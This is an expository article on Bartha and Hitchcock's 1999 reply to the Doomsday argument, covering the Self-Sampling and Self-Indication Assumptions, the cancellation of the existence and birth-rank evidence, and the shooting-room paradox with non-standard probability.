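# Bartha and Hitchcock's "No One Knows the Date or the Hour": a 1999 reply to the Doomsday argument

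## The Doomsday argument and the 1999 reply

The Doomsday argument infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably end sooner than we had thought. In "No One Knows the Date or the Hour" (1999), the philosophers Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock agreed that someone who takes their own existence for granted should treat being alive now as a reason to expect an earlier end. But they argued that existing at all is a reason to expect a later one. In simple cases the two reasons cancel, and we learn nothing about when humanity will end from the fact that we are alive today.

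### A worked example

A person's birth rank is their place in the order of all human births. The figures below come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), and other writers reuse them. He puts the rank of people now alive at about 60 billionth.

Suppose only two futures are possible. In the first, Doom sooner, 200 billion humans will ever live. In the second, Doom later, 200 trillion will. After considering nuclear war, asteroids and other threats, you feel fairly hopeful, so you give Doom sooner a probability of 0.05 and Doom later 0.95. These are your priors, the probabilities you hold before taking your birth rank into account.

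Bayes's theorem is the rule for revising them. For each hypothesis you need a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. You multiply each prior by its likelihood and then divide by the sum of the two products, so that the results add up to one. What comes out is the posterior, the probability you should hold once the evidence is in:

P(sooner | rank) = P(rank | sooner) × P(sooner) ÷ [P(rank | sooner) × P(sooner) + P(rank | later) × P(later)]

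If you were equally likely to have any birth rank, your chance of being the 60 billionth person born would be one in 200 billion under Doom sooner and one in 200 trillion under Doom later.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of your rank | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom sooner (200 billion humans) | 0.05 | 1 in 200 billion | about 0.98 |
| Doom later (200 trillion humans) | 0.95 | 1 in 200 trillion | about 0.02 |

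The odds start at 19 to 1 against Doom sooner. Your birth rank is 1,000 times more likely if Doom sooner is true than if Doom later is true, so the odds become 1,000 to 19 in favour of Doom sooner.

Any exact rank would have been very improbable whatever the total, as people new to the argument often object, but only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, pointed out that the answer stays the same if you replace the exact rank with a range. Suppose your evidence is only that you are among the first 200 billion humans. That is certain under Doom sooner and has one chance in 1,000 under Doom later, so the ratio is again 1,000.

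Whatever your prior, the argument raises your probability for Doom sooner, unless you were already certain one way or the other. A prior of 1 per cent rises to about 91 per cent, one in a thousand rises to about 50 per cent, and one in a million rises to only about one in a thousand. The physicist Ken Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, wrote out the general rule and reached the same conclusion, that the posterior comes close to certainty unless the prior was around one in a thousand or lower.

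Mark Greenberg, reviewing a book on the subject for the London Review of Books in 1999, described the argument's conclusion as an instruction to raise whatever probability of fairly early extinction our best evidence supports. The argument doesn't set a date, and even "sooner" can be a long way off, because it counts births and not years. On Doom sooner, another 140 billion people are yet to be born. In "The Doomsday Argument", a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom imagines a world population that levels out at 12 billion with lifespans of about 80 years. At that rate the remaining births would take about nine centuries, and with a smaller population they would take much longer.

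### The Self-Sampling Assumption

Bayes's theorem is mathematics, and the priors are whatever you find reasonable. The Doomsday argument's surprising conclusion comes from the likelihoods, and in particular from the assumption that you were equally likely to be born at any point in the order of births. That assumption needs justification.

The Doomsday argument is usually compared to drawing a ball from one of two urns, one holding balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You pick an urn without knowing which it is, draw a ball at random, and get number 7. If you thought the two urns equally likely beforehand, you should now be 99.999 per cent sure that you have the smaller one. Few people dispute this inference, but it relies on the ball being drawn at random, and nobody drew us at random from all the humans who will ever live.

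Bostrom's name for the principle that fills the gap is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA): one should reason as if one were a random sample from all observers in one's reference class. The reference class is the group among whom one counts oneself as typical, and where its boundary lies is a standing dispute. If it contains all humans who ever live, and nobody else, then SSA gives

P(R = r | N = n) = 1/n, for every r from 1 to n,

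where N is the total number of humans and R is your birth rank. Both likelihoods in the table come straight from this formula. Without it the argument cannot start.

Bostrom treats SSA as a rule about how confident to be, not as a claim that some physical process placed us at a random point in history. His case for it rests partly on examples where it seems to give the right answer. In one, a dungeon holds a hundred prisoners, ninety in cells painted blue on the outside and ten in cells painted red. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of the cell should be 90 per cent confident that it is blue, and if all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win.

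That example is a little too easy, since the prisoners do not know where they are, whereas we know roughly where we stand in history. So Bostrom adds a second, the Incubator, which is closer to the Doomsday case. A machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. On tails it stops. On heads it creates one more person in each of cells 2 to 100. You wake in a cell, knowing all this, and SSA's defender gives heads and tails 50 per cent each. You then step outside and find that you were in cell 1. You were certain to be there if the coin landed tails, but had only a one in a hundred chance if it landed heads, so the probability of tails rises to 100/101, or about 99 per cent. Finding yourself early in the sequence is evidence against the larger population, just as a low birth rank is evidence against Doom later.

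A thought experiment also shows why, on this reasoning, an early birth rank must favour Doom sooner. Suppose someone with amnesia is shut in a room, does not know their birth rank, and holds priors of 0.05 for Doom sooner and 0.95 for the alternative. Learning that their rank was above 200 billion would refute Doom sooner. A lower rank must therefore support it, because otherwise learning their rank could only reduce its probability. By SSA, the amnesiac should assign a probability of only about 5.1 per cent to a rank within the first 200 billion. Such a rank would raise the probability of Doom sooner to 98 per cent, and any other would reduce it to zero. The average of these two results, weighted by how likely each is, equals the original 5 per cent.

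Unlike the amnesiac, real people have always known approximately when they were born, so their birth rank is old evidence. It already has a probability of one, and ordinary Bayesian updating on a certainty changes nothing. Bostrom replied in 1996 that what matters is whether you have ever taken the fact fully into account, not when you learned it. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how much a person should imagine not knowing. The amnesiac has forgotten their birth rank but still knows that they exist.

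### What Carter and Leslie each contributed

The Doomsday argument is named after the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. Carter thought of it first, in the early 1980s according to Milan Ćirković's *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, but did not publish it. The paper of his that writers tend to cite, *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), is instead about how many highly improbable steps led to life like ours. Leslie heard rumours of Carter's idea from the physicist Frank Tipler and gave the first clear statement of it in print in 1989. Over the following years he set it in a Bayesian framework, insisted that the priors must come from ordinary evidence about real dangers, and answered objections in more than a dozen papers and a book, *The End of the World* (1996). He thought that if the risks are greater than we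 supposed, we have more reason to work at reducing them.

Carter later endorsed the thesis and credited Leslie with developing it. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, Carter (2004) spread probability evenly over all observers sufficiently like ourselves, and called it a "rather obvious" conclusion that our civilisation is unlikely to have a much larger number of people still to come. He added that this could happen without a catastrophe, through a slow and perhaps deliberate decline in numbers.

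The urn version may not be faithful to Carter. McCutcheon recalls in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* that Leslie was working "only from rumours", and he thinks the result is too crude. His own reconstruction begins with uncertainty about what share of human-like species die out early. If every share from none to all is equally probable, an early birth rank raises the probability of Doom sooner from 50 per cent to about 86 per cent. The urn version raises it from 50 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Both versions raise the probability, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how one sets up the problem, so the 0.98 is not a reliable estimate. McCutcheon counts Bartha and Hitchcock among those who replied to the simpler version.

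### The 1999 paper

Bartha was at the University of British Columbia. The journal lists Hitchcock under Rice University but gives a postal address for him at the California Institute of Technology. Their paper appeared in September 1999 in the supplement to volume 66 of *Philosophy of Science*, on pages S339 to S353. The title echoes Matthew 24:36, where Jesus says that no one knows the day or the hour of the end. The subtitle, *An Unorthodox Application of Rev. Bayes's Theorem*, plays on Thomas Bayes's being a clergyman.

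The paper's abstract contains three claims. In the first, Bartha and Hitchcock concede to Carter and Leslie that if we take our existence for granted, being alive at this point in history does count towards Doom sooner. That condition is important. In the worked example, the concession amounts to accepting the move from 5 to 98 per cent for anyone whose existence was never in question.

The second claim removes that condition. Bartha and Hitchcock write that our existing at all favours Doom later. The idea is that a history with more people offers more chances of being one of them. Bostrom gives the name Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) to the general principle that one's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. He rejects it because he thinks it supports absurd conclusions in cosmology. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*,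 defends the same line of reply and describes it as two opposite shifts that cancel. No one learns of their own existence as news, so Bartha and Hitchcock need some way to treat it as evidence. They use what they call a hypothetical approach to the problem of old evidence. In the Incubator, someone who followed them would disagree with SSA's defender before leaving the cell, because they would not start at 50 per cent.

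The third claim limits the other two, since the cancellation holds "in simple cases". Bartha and Hitchcock say that more complex cases suggest giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. They would instead use non-standard probability, which uses infinitesimals and allows equal chances over an infinite population. A companion paper of the same year, *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*, discusses a puzzle that Leslie devised in connection with the Doomsday argument.

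### How it differs from Eckhardt's rejection

Bartha and Hitchcock name only one critic in their abstract, William Eckhardt, and they disagree with him. In *A Shooting-Room View of Doomsday* (1997) and an earlier paper, Eckhardt attacked the step that they accept. Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, distinguishes two objections in this work.

One objection is that birth ranks are not random. People arrive in order, so a better model than the urn is a machine that expels numbered tokens in order, one a minute, and stops after either 50 (early doom) or 100 (late doom). Token 17 drops out in the seventeenth minute in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is one and the prior probabilities don't change. In the other objection, Eckhardt asks how a random selection made today could give proper weight to people who do not exist yet.

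The first of these now looks weaker. Franceschi describes a machine that secretly picks a ball at random, then ejects the balls in order from number 1 up to the one it picked. Although the balls come out in sequence, the last is still a random draw and still favours the smaller urn. More basically, SSA never required a draw. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), who apply their own method to the Doomsday argument and other problems in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compare SSA with a game show in which a prize lies behind one of three doors. You can give each door one chance in three without supposing that anyone placed the prize at random.

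The second objection is stronger. Franceschi imagines an urn that holds ten balls when you draw, to which someone may or may not add 990 more afterwards. Drawing number 5 gives you no information about whether the others will be added. If the eventual number of humans is also not yet settled, this urn may be the better model of our position. Leslie conceded that his argument is much weaker in an indeterministic world.

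Eckhardt can agree with Bartha and Hitchcock on the final figure, 5 per cent in the worked example, while disagreeing about how to reach it. He holds that birth rank was never evidence about doom. Bartha and Hitchcock accept that it is evidence, given that one exists, so they do not have to win the dispute over random sampling. They must instead find an opposing factor of 1,000, and they look for it in the fact that one exists at all.

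## How existence and birth rank cancel out

Your existence, like your birth rank, is old evidence. You have been certain that you exist for as long as you have been certain of anything, so it is hard to see how that fact could change your mind about when humanity will end.

Bayesian updating, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, needs evidence that begins with a probability above zero and below one, and learning the evidence raises that probability to one. If the probability is one already, then for any hypothesis H and evidence E

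P(H | E) = P(H and E) ÷ P(E) = P(H) ÷ 1 = P(H)

and your opinion of H stays where it was. The usual example of the problem of old evidence is Mercury. Astronomers had known for more than fifty years before 1915 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right figure, and physicists took this as strong support for it. Yet everyone was already certain of the figure, so by the formula it could not have supported anything.

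One remedy is to ask what probabilities you would have held without the evidence, and to update those instead. Bartha and Hitchcock call their version "a hypothetical approach". For Mercury, you would imagine a physicist in 1915 who knew everything in the textbooks except the extra turning of the planet's orbit. The exercise is odder for existence, because you have to imagine someone who knows all about nuclear war and asteroids but does not know whether they will ever be born. The amnesiac in the usual defence of the Doomsday argument has forgotten only their birth rank, whereas here you also set aside your existence, then update on the two facts one at a time.

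Bostrom, in the notes to his online archive of papers on the Doomsday Argument, disparagingly calls this the "disembodied souls approach". Leslie had made the same complaint in 1992 about an earlier version of the idea, writing that we were never "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied". The calculation needs only a set of probabilities for the different human histories, assigned without assuming that you are in them, so it doesn't require souls.

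### The calculation

A reconstruction of Bartha and Hitchcock's calculation can start from a pool of M possible people, of whom N will actually live at some time. If you are as likely as anyone else in the pool to be one of them, your chance of existing is N/M. If you do exist, SSA gives you a chance of 1/N of having any particular birth rank. Multiply the two:

P(you exist and your rank is r | N) = (N/M) × (1/N) = 1/M, for every r from 1 to N

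N cancels out because a larger population makes you more likely to exist and, by exactly the same factor, less likely to have your actual birth rank.

Suppose the pool holds a quadrillion possible people. With the standard numbers, your chance of existing is one in 5,000 under Doom sooner and one in five under Doom later. The ratio is 1 to 1,000, and it would be the same for any pool of at least 200 trillion people.

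| What you have taken into account | Odds on Doom sooner | Probability of Doom sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ordinary risks | 1 to 19 | 5 per cent |
| Also that you exist | 1 to 19,000 | about 0.005 per cent |
| Also that you are about the 60 billionth person | 1 to 19 | 5 per cent |

Nobody who knows roughly when they were born has to believe the middle row, which looks absurdly optimistic. In *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson gives an everyday example of the same step. A musician on tour wakes up in a hotel room, too hung over to remember who they are. Only a quarter of musicians have lasting careers, but those who do spend three times as much time in hotel rooms on tour as the others. The musician should therefore put the chance of a lasting career at one half, not one quarter. When their memory comes back, they may well have to lower that estimate.

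Some evidence suggests that the reconstruction is close to the original. The philosophers Darren Bradley and Branden Fitelson cite the 1999 paper for the 1/N step. A step much like the existence step appears in Bartha and Hitchcock's companion paper, *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*, where a character called George may be summoned to play a game of unknown length. His being summoned corresponds to a person's being born in the Doomsday case. Bartha and Hitchcock multiply the prior probability of each length by George's chance of being summoned in a game that long, and they remark that his learning that he is in the game "vastly increases the probability of a long game".

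In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, the physicists Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) make the result more intuitive by comparing the two human histories to two roads, one with few houses and one with many. A house picked at random from the two roads together is probably on the long road. But if we then learn that it is the seventh house from the north end, the two roads are equally likely, because each has exactly one seventh house. In the same way, each history contains exactly one 60 billionth person.

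The existence step applies the Self-Indication Assumption. Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, defines it as favouring hypotheses with many observers over those with few, other things being equal, but does not specify by how much. The cancellation needs an exact amount. Bostrom (2002), in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, specifies that a hypothesis with twice as many observers must get twice the credence. If existence favoured larger populations only in proportion to the square root of their size, the final probability of Doom sooner in the standard example would be about 62 per cent, not 5. The pool model gives the right proportion automatically, because your chance of existing is N/M.

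In the Incubator, where tails creates one person and heads creates a hundred, someone who reasons this way gives tails a probability of 1/101 on waking. They raise it only to one half when they learn they are in cell 1.

### A world of one, two or three people

In *Monty Hall, Doomsday and confirmation*, Bradley and Fitelson (2003) work through a case small enough to check by hand. The universe will contain one, two or three people, created in order, and each total has a prior probability of 1/3. You learn that you are the second person created.

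Bartha and Hitchcock use the same likelihoods as the Doomsday argument. Being number 2 is impossible if there is only one person, has a chance of 1/2 if there are two, and has a chance of 1/3 if there are three. The overall probability of your being number 2 is 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/18. Bayes's theorem then gives a posterior of (1/6) ÷ (5/18) = 3/5 for a total of two people and 2/5 for a total of three, so the smaller population is more probable.

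Bradley and Fitelson do not include an existence step. This reconstruction adds one by assuming a pool of three possible people. Your chance of existing is then 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on whether one, two or three of them exist.

| Total population | Prior | Rank 2 only | Existence only | Existence and rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Two | 1/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Three | 1/3 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

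Totals of two and three people end up equally probable, as they began, but the probability of a total of one has fallen from 1/3 to zero. So you have learned something from your rank, which always rules out smaller totals. Kopf and colleagues prove that, in general, after both steps you have the prior you started with, except that totals below your rank are ruled out and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to one. Bartha and Hitchcock's statement that our existence now gives "no information" about doom is therefore exactly right only if every total under consideration is at least as large as our rank, as both totals are in the standard example.

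The forecast that remains can be far from gloomy. Hanson supposes that humanity ends when its population reaches 10 to the power d, with d equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20. The population is already about 10 to the power 10, which rules out values of d below 10. Now d is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 20, and the median forecast is that the population will grow another 100,000-fold before the end.

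Bradley and Fitelson also separate two questions that are easily confused. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second, so favouring depends only on the likelihoods. Which hypothesis you should then think more probable also depends on the priors. Suppose you began by giving a total of three people a probability of 0.8, and the other two totals 0.1 each. Being number 2 would still favour a total of two over a total of three by 3 to 2, but you would end up about 84 per cent sure that there were three.

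Answering the question about favouring requires weaker assumptions. The priors can be anything above zero, and the likelihood of a given rank only has to fall as the total rises, not equal 1/N exactly. Bradley and Fitelson note that the philosopher Elliott Sober disputes even this. They think the most sophisticated versions of the Doomsday argument, including the one in the 1999 paper, begin with the question about favouring.

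This distinction makes Bartha and Hitchcock's concession easier to understand. Carter and Leslie are right that learning your rank favours the smaller population. In the last two columns of the table, it raises the odds of two people against three from 2:3 to even, an increase by the same factor as in Bradley and Fitelson's own calculation. The odds are then even because they have returned to what they were before you counted your existence.

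### What the cancellation assumes

The pool of possible people has to be the same on every hypothesis. If it contained only those who actually get to live, M would equal N, everyone in it would be certain to exist, and the product would be 1/N. The worked example would then end at 98 per cent after all. Bostrom takes a view close to this. He holds that you should think of yourself as a sample from the observers who actually exist, not from all those who might have. (The pool also has to be finite for N/M to make sense as it stands.)

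Bostrom too accepts the cancellation when the pool consists of real people. Suppose you know that the universe contains a million civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion each, but not which kind ours is. Most people live in the large civilisations, so being human is 1,000 times more probable if humanity is a large one. But being among the first 200 billion of your species is 1,000 times more probable if humanity is a small one, so you return to your original estimate, using only SSA. The disagreement is over whether people who merely might have existed should count in the same way as the real people in other civilisations.

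Equal chances within the pool matter less. Kopf and colleagues show that some ranks can be likelier for you than others, as long as your chance of having a given rank does not depend on how many people come after it. Someone who reads English, for example, was never very likely to be the first human, but this doesn't matter because it is equally true on either hypothesis. They worry more about someone who knows of nuclear weapons. That knowledge is evidence of living late, but it may also bear directly on how long humanity will last, in which case rank and total are no longer independent.

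Olum uses two thought experiments to test the assumption about how people are picked, and reports that Bartha and Hitchcock discussed similar ones. You are one of a very large number of subjects, each waiting alone. The experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads she puts ten people in rooms 1 to 10, and on tails a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. In the random protocol, she picks everyone at random from the pool of subjects. In the guaranteed protocol, she always includes you, assigns you one of the rooms at random, and fills the rest with other subjects.

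| Protocol | Probability of tails when you are in a room | Probability of tails when you know it is one of rooms 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Guaranteed | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Olum expects everyone to agree about these figures. Under the random protocol, being in a room is evidence that favours the larger group by 100 to 1, and learning your room number cancels it. Under the guaranteed protocol, you would be in a room however the coin fell, so being in one favours neither group size. Your room number is then the only evidence about the coin, and you get the Doomsday argument's answer.

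Olum argues that being born is more like the random protocol, because everyone in it can reason in the same way. Heads leaves only ten places, so the experimenter can guarantee a place to ten people at most. If a thousand people are sitting in rooms, at least 990 of them had no guarantee. To treat your own birth as guaranteed, you would have to think that you were bound to exist however history went, while nearly everyone else in a large population was not. Knowing that you exist doesn't justify this, because a subject in the random protocol also knows that they have been picked and still has to take into account how likely that was.

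This seems a good argument against one way of taking existence for granted, but it doesn't settle the question for someone like Bostrom, who rejects the idea that we are picked from a pool of possible people.

Olum then changes the timing to make the experiments more like history. The experimenter fills rooms 1 to 10, and then the person in room 10 tosses a coin to decide whether 990 more people will follow. If the experimenter picks people at random, finding yourself in an early room gives you no information about the coin. To recover the Doomsday argument's answer, the experimenter would have to know in advance how the coin would fall, so that she could place you at random among the first ten rooms or among all thousand, depending on the result. Olum suspects that this is why Leslie thought his argument depended on the absence of radical indeterminism.

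Bartha and Hitchcock had noticed something very similar. In a note to the companion paper, they describe a rigged version of George's game, in which the organiser has rolled the dice beforehand and made sure that George will take part. His place in the queue then depends on the length of the game. They call this version "particularly relevant" to the Doomsday argument and refer the reader to their 1999 paper.

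### Which probability the 5 per cent is

Bartha and Hitchcock were not the first to find the cancellation. Bostrom gives priority to the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks, who used something like it in 1992, though "not very transparently". Bostrom credits Kopf, Krtouš and Page with first showing that the cancellation is exact, and thinks that Bartha and Hitchcock discovered it independently. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, even Ćirković, who rejects the Self-Indication Assumption, considers it beyond doubt that the cancellation is exact.

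So the arithmetic is common ground, and the dispute is about where to start. Kopf and colleagues distinguish P₀(N), the probability that a human history contains N people, from P(N), the probability that you are in a history of N people. On their assumptions the two are related by

P(N) = N × P₀(N) ÷ E₀

where E₀ is the average total that P₀ leads you to expect. If you start from P₀, your birth rank does no more than rule out the totals that are too small. If you start from P, you need the Doomsday argument to correct it. They think P₀ is the more basic of the two, since it is what a theory of human history would give you. For that reason they call the Doomsday argument unnecessary, and say they cannot claim to have proved it wrong.

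Suppose the 5 per cent for Doom sooner is a value of P, and so already allows for your existence. Dividing by N to get back to P₀ gives odds of 1,000 to 19 in favour of Doom sooner, or 98 per cent. Anyone who starts with that value of P must have thought, before considering their own existence, that humanity would almost certainly stop at 200 billion. But people usually arrive at a figure like 5 per cent by thinking about wars, diseases and asteroids, without asking whether they would exist in each case, so it looks much more like P₀, the reading that Bartha and Hitchcock need.

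Dieks (2001) offers another reading in *The Probability of Doom*, where he calls the Doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective" because it relates a prior to a posterior without fixing the value of either. Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, adds that our ordinary estimates already reflect our knowledge of when we live, so the 5 per cent probability of Doom sooner is already a posterior. In the standard example, if you forgot the date, you would have to lower your odds on Doom sooner to 1 to 19,000. Remembering it would bring them back to 1 to 19. Dieks insists that this does not rely on the Self-Indication Assumption, but Bostrom calls him a "closet supporter" of it, and the odds after forgetting the date are the ones that the assumption gives.

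## Infinite populations and the shooting-room paradox

The cancellation depends on M, the number of possible people, since your chance of existing is N/M. If there is no limit to how many people there could have been, M is infinite and your chance of existing is zero whether humanity ends sooner or later. Applying Bayes's theorem then means dividing zero by zero.

Countable additivity rules out giving everyone in an infinite pool the same chance. Suppose the possible people stand in an endless queue, and you are equally likely to have any place in it. The probabilities of all the places should add up to one, because you must be somewhere in the queue. But they add up to zero if each is zero, and to infinity if each is the same positive number, however small.

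The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought the fault lay with the rule of countable additivity. His example was a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number, each equally likely to win. Countable additivity rules out such a lottery. However you distribute the probabilities, you can be 99 per cent sure that the winner lies below some particular number, although infinitely many tickets lie above it. According to Bartha's (2004) *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, de Finetti found it strange that a merely formal axiom should impose this bias on everyone.

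In their companion paper, *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*, Bartha and Hitchcock use a puzzle of Leslie's to explain how giving up countable additivity would work. They do not explain this in the abstract of their Doomsday paper.

### The shooting room

An executioner has an infinite population to draw on. He calls one person into a room, then nine, then ninety, and so on, so that by round n he has called 10ⁿ⁻¹ people in all. He never calls anyone twice. In each round he rolls two dice. If they show double six, he kills everyone in the room and the game ends. Otherwise the people in the room leave unharmed and he calls the next group.

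The probability that the dice will never show double six is zero. When double six comes up, 90 per cent of everyone who has entered is in the room (or 100 per cent, if it happens in the first round).

George has just entered the room and will die only if two fair dice show double six, so he puts his chance of dying at 1/36. His mother, Tracy, later hears that George took part and that the game is over. She knows that about 90 per cent of the players died and has no reason to think George was luckier than the rest, so she puts the chance that he is dead at 0.9.

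Both answers look right, yet George and Tracy seem to have the same information. Tracy knows that the game has ended, but George was already certain that it would. As with old evidence, learning something that already has a probability of one should not change any other probabilities.

### Why countable additivity gives 1/36

To solve the puzzle, Bartha and Hitchcock suppose that everyone in the population has a draft number and that the executioner calls people in the order of those numbers. They also assume that the dice and the draft numbers are independent.

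Let q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on be the prior probabilities that George's number puts him in the first group, the second, the third and so on. He enters the room with the third group only if the first two rolls both miss double six, and the same goes for every other group. So

P(George enters) = q₁ + q₂ × (35/36) + q₃ × (35/36)² + …

The probability that he dies is the same sum with every term multiplied by 1/36, because he faces one roll of the dice whichever group he is in. Dividing this sum by the original leaves 1/36, whatever the priors were. In *The Snake Eyes Paradox*, Reeves and Ivanhoe (2023) reach the same result for a version in which each group is twice the size of the one before.

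With a countably additive prior, George's entering does not change the certainty that the game will end. Tracy must therefore also put the probability that George died at 1/36, even though 90 per cent of the players died. Suppose George has a 1/2 chance of being in the first group, 1/4 of being in the second, 1/8 of being in the third, and so on. If he took part in a game that lasted five rounds, the chance that he was in the last group is only 1 in 31.

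A flatter prior still produces the bias, but only in longer games. George could think himself equally likely to have any of the first trillion draft numbers, and less and less likely to have higher ones. If Tracy learned that the game had lasted between two and thirteen rounds, she could rightly assign a probability of 0.9. But the fact that George took part makes a longer game more probable, and in a long enough game he was almost certainly in one of the earlier groups.

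Bartha and Hitchcock find this unsatisfactory. George and Tracy know nothing about how the executioner assigned the draft numbers, so they have no reason to favour the early ones.

### Equal chances

Equal chances cause no trouble if the population is finite. In a "safe game", a version that the philosopher Richard Johns first thought of, the executioner stops after K rounds even if he has never rolled double six, and the last group goes free. Everyone in the population then has the same chance of having any given draft number.

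The probability that the game is safe, given that George takes part, is then the expected number of people called in safe games divided by the expected number called in all games. A safe game calls 10ᴷ⁻¹ people and has a probability of (35/36)ᴷ. Multiplied together, these come to one tenth of (350/36)ᴷ. For a high cap, the games that end in double six contribute about 1/314 of the same quantity, so

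P(safe | George takes part) ≈ (1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/314) = 157/162, or about 0.97

With a cap of 500 rounds, the prior probability of a safe game, one with no double six, is less than one in a million. But a safe game calls so many people that George, once in the room, should be about 97 per cent sure he is in one. The probability that his game ends in double six is then 5/162, and if it does, he has a 0.9 chance of being in the group that dies. Multiplying the two gives 1/36. Tracy knows that the game did end in double six, so she is right to put George's probability of dying at 0.9. Her information makes such a large difference because George's taking part had made that ending very improbable.

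To remove the cap, Bartha and Hitchcock use non-standard analysis, a branch of mathematics that adds infinite and infinitesimal numbers to the ordinary ones and keeps the usual rules of arithmetic. You can picture each new number as an endless list. The list 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents an infinitesimal one. Multiplying them term by term gives 1, 1, 1, …, which represents the number one. Bartha and Hitchcock then let both the cap and the population be infinite numbers of this kind. Every draft number has the same infinitesimal probability, and the same calculation as before gives a result that differs from 157/162 by an infinitesimal.

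This version still isn't Leslie's game, because it allows infinite draft numbers and infinitely late rounds. Bartha and Hitchcock remove these in two further stages, and their final probabilities are ordinary real numbers. They compare the infinitesimals to imaginary numbers, which can help prove theorems about real numbers, and say that nobody has to hold infinitesimal degrees of belief. The final probabilities are not countably additive. Given that George takes part, the game has probability zero of lasting any particular finite number of rounds, yet the probability that its length is finite is 5/162.

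Bartha and Hitchcock also have to justify updating on George's taking part. This event has either a probability of zero or no probability at all, so they can't use the usual formula for conditional probability, which would divide by that probability. They give the example of a dart that is equally likely to hit any point on a square board. It has zero probability of landing exactly on the horizontal line across the middle, but if it did, the chance that it was in the left half would clearly be 1/2. You can get this answer by widening the line into a strip and then letting the strip shrink. Their calculation for George works in a similar way.

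### Being called and existing

George's call makes long games more probable, just as your existence makes large populations more probable. In the standard Doomsday example this effect is limited, because Doom later contains only 1,000 times as many people as Doom sooner. The shooting room has no such limit, so the probability of an endless game rises from zero to 157/162.

George has not yet taken the second step, which in the Doomsday case is learning your birth rank. Suppose he learns that his draft number is 7. He is then in the second group, so the game cannot have ended in the first round. Apart from that, his probabilities return to the ordinary ones for dice, and the game is again certain to end. The same cancellation occurs in the finite case.

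Someone who reasons by SSA alone does not infer from George's being called that the game is likely to be long, and treats him as a random player in whatever game takes place. His chance of dying is then 1 if the first roll is double six and 0.9 otherwise, which averages about 0.9. The blog post *Snake Eyes Paradox* makes the same comparison for the doubling version, where SSA gives a little over one half. With SIA, all the probability goes to the endless game, and the post suggests that the probability of death may be undefined.

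### Leslie on determinism

Leslie thought the answer depended on whether the dice were deterministic. In his 1992 statement of the puzzle, he said your panic should vanish if even a demon who knew everything about the situation couldn't predict the dice. He later wrote that if the process is fully deterministic, "you must expect disaster".

Bartha and Hitchcock reply that Leslie must be assuming that a deterministic game is bound to end. If George knew that the game would end, he would be in Tracy's position and should say 0.9. But determinism implies only that the outcome is already settled, and that outcome could be an endless game. Robin Hanson had made a related complaint in *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room* (1996), where he called the puzzle an explicit counterexample to the Doomsday argument and thought that Leslie was confused about why it was one.

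Leslie's answer would be correct in the rigged version of the game, where George is certain to take part and the draft numbers are not independent of the dice. So the disagreement with Leslie is about whether anything guaranteed George a place in the game.

| Assumption about George's place | George's answer | Tracy's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Countably additive prior | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Equal chance of every draft number | 1/36 | 0.9 |
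| Guaranteed a random place in the game | about 0.9 | about 0.9 |

### Betting on an infinite lottery

McCutcheon (2018), in *Unbounded expectations and the Shooting Room*, attacks both of Bartha and Hitchcock's analyses. He objects to countably additive priors because a group of people who hold them can be sure to lose money. All the potential players are in the same position, so they should have the same prior. If each gives a probability of 10 per cent to being in the second group, which has nine places, each should think it fair to take a bet that pays 90 cents if they are in that group and costs them 10 cents otherwise. But if a thousand of them take the bet, at most nine can win, so together they will lose at least $91.

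Seven journals rejected the paper, but this arithmetic is easy to check. It is less clear whether the result matters, since no individual is sure to lose. McCutcheon thinks a group's sure loss is just as damaging as an individual's when the group's members regard one another as peers. Bartha and Hitchcock could accept this, because it gives them another reason to prefer equal chances.

De Finetti's solution, a probability of zero for every ticket, exposes a single person to a sure loss. At that probability, a one-dollar bet against a ticket pays nothing if the ticket loses and costs a dollar if it wins. Someone who makes this bet on every ticket is certain to lose a dollar. This did not persuade de Finetti. According to Howson (2008), in *De finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence*, he thought countable additivity demanded more than a genuine rule of consistency could.

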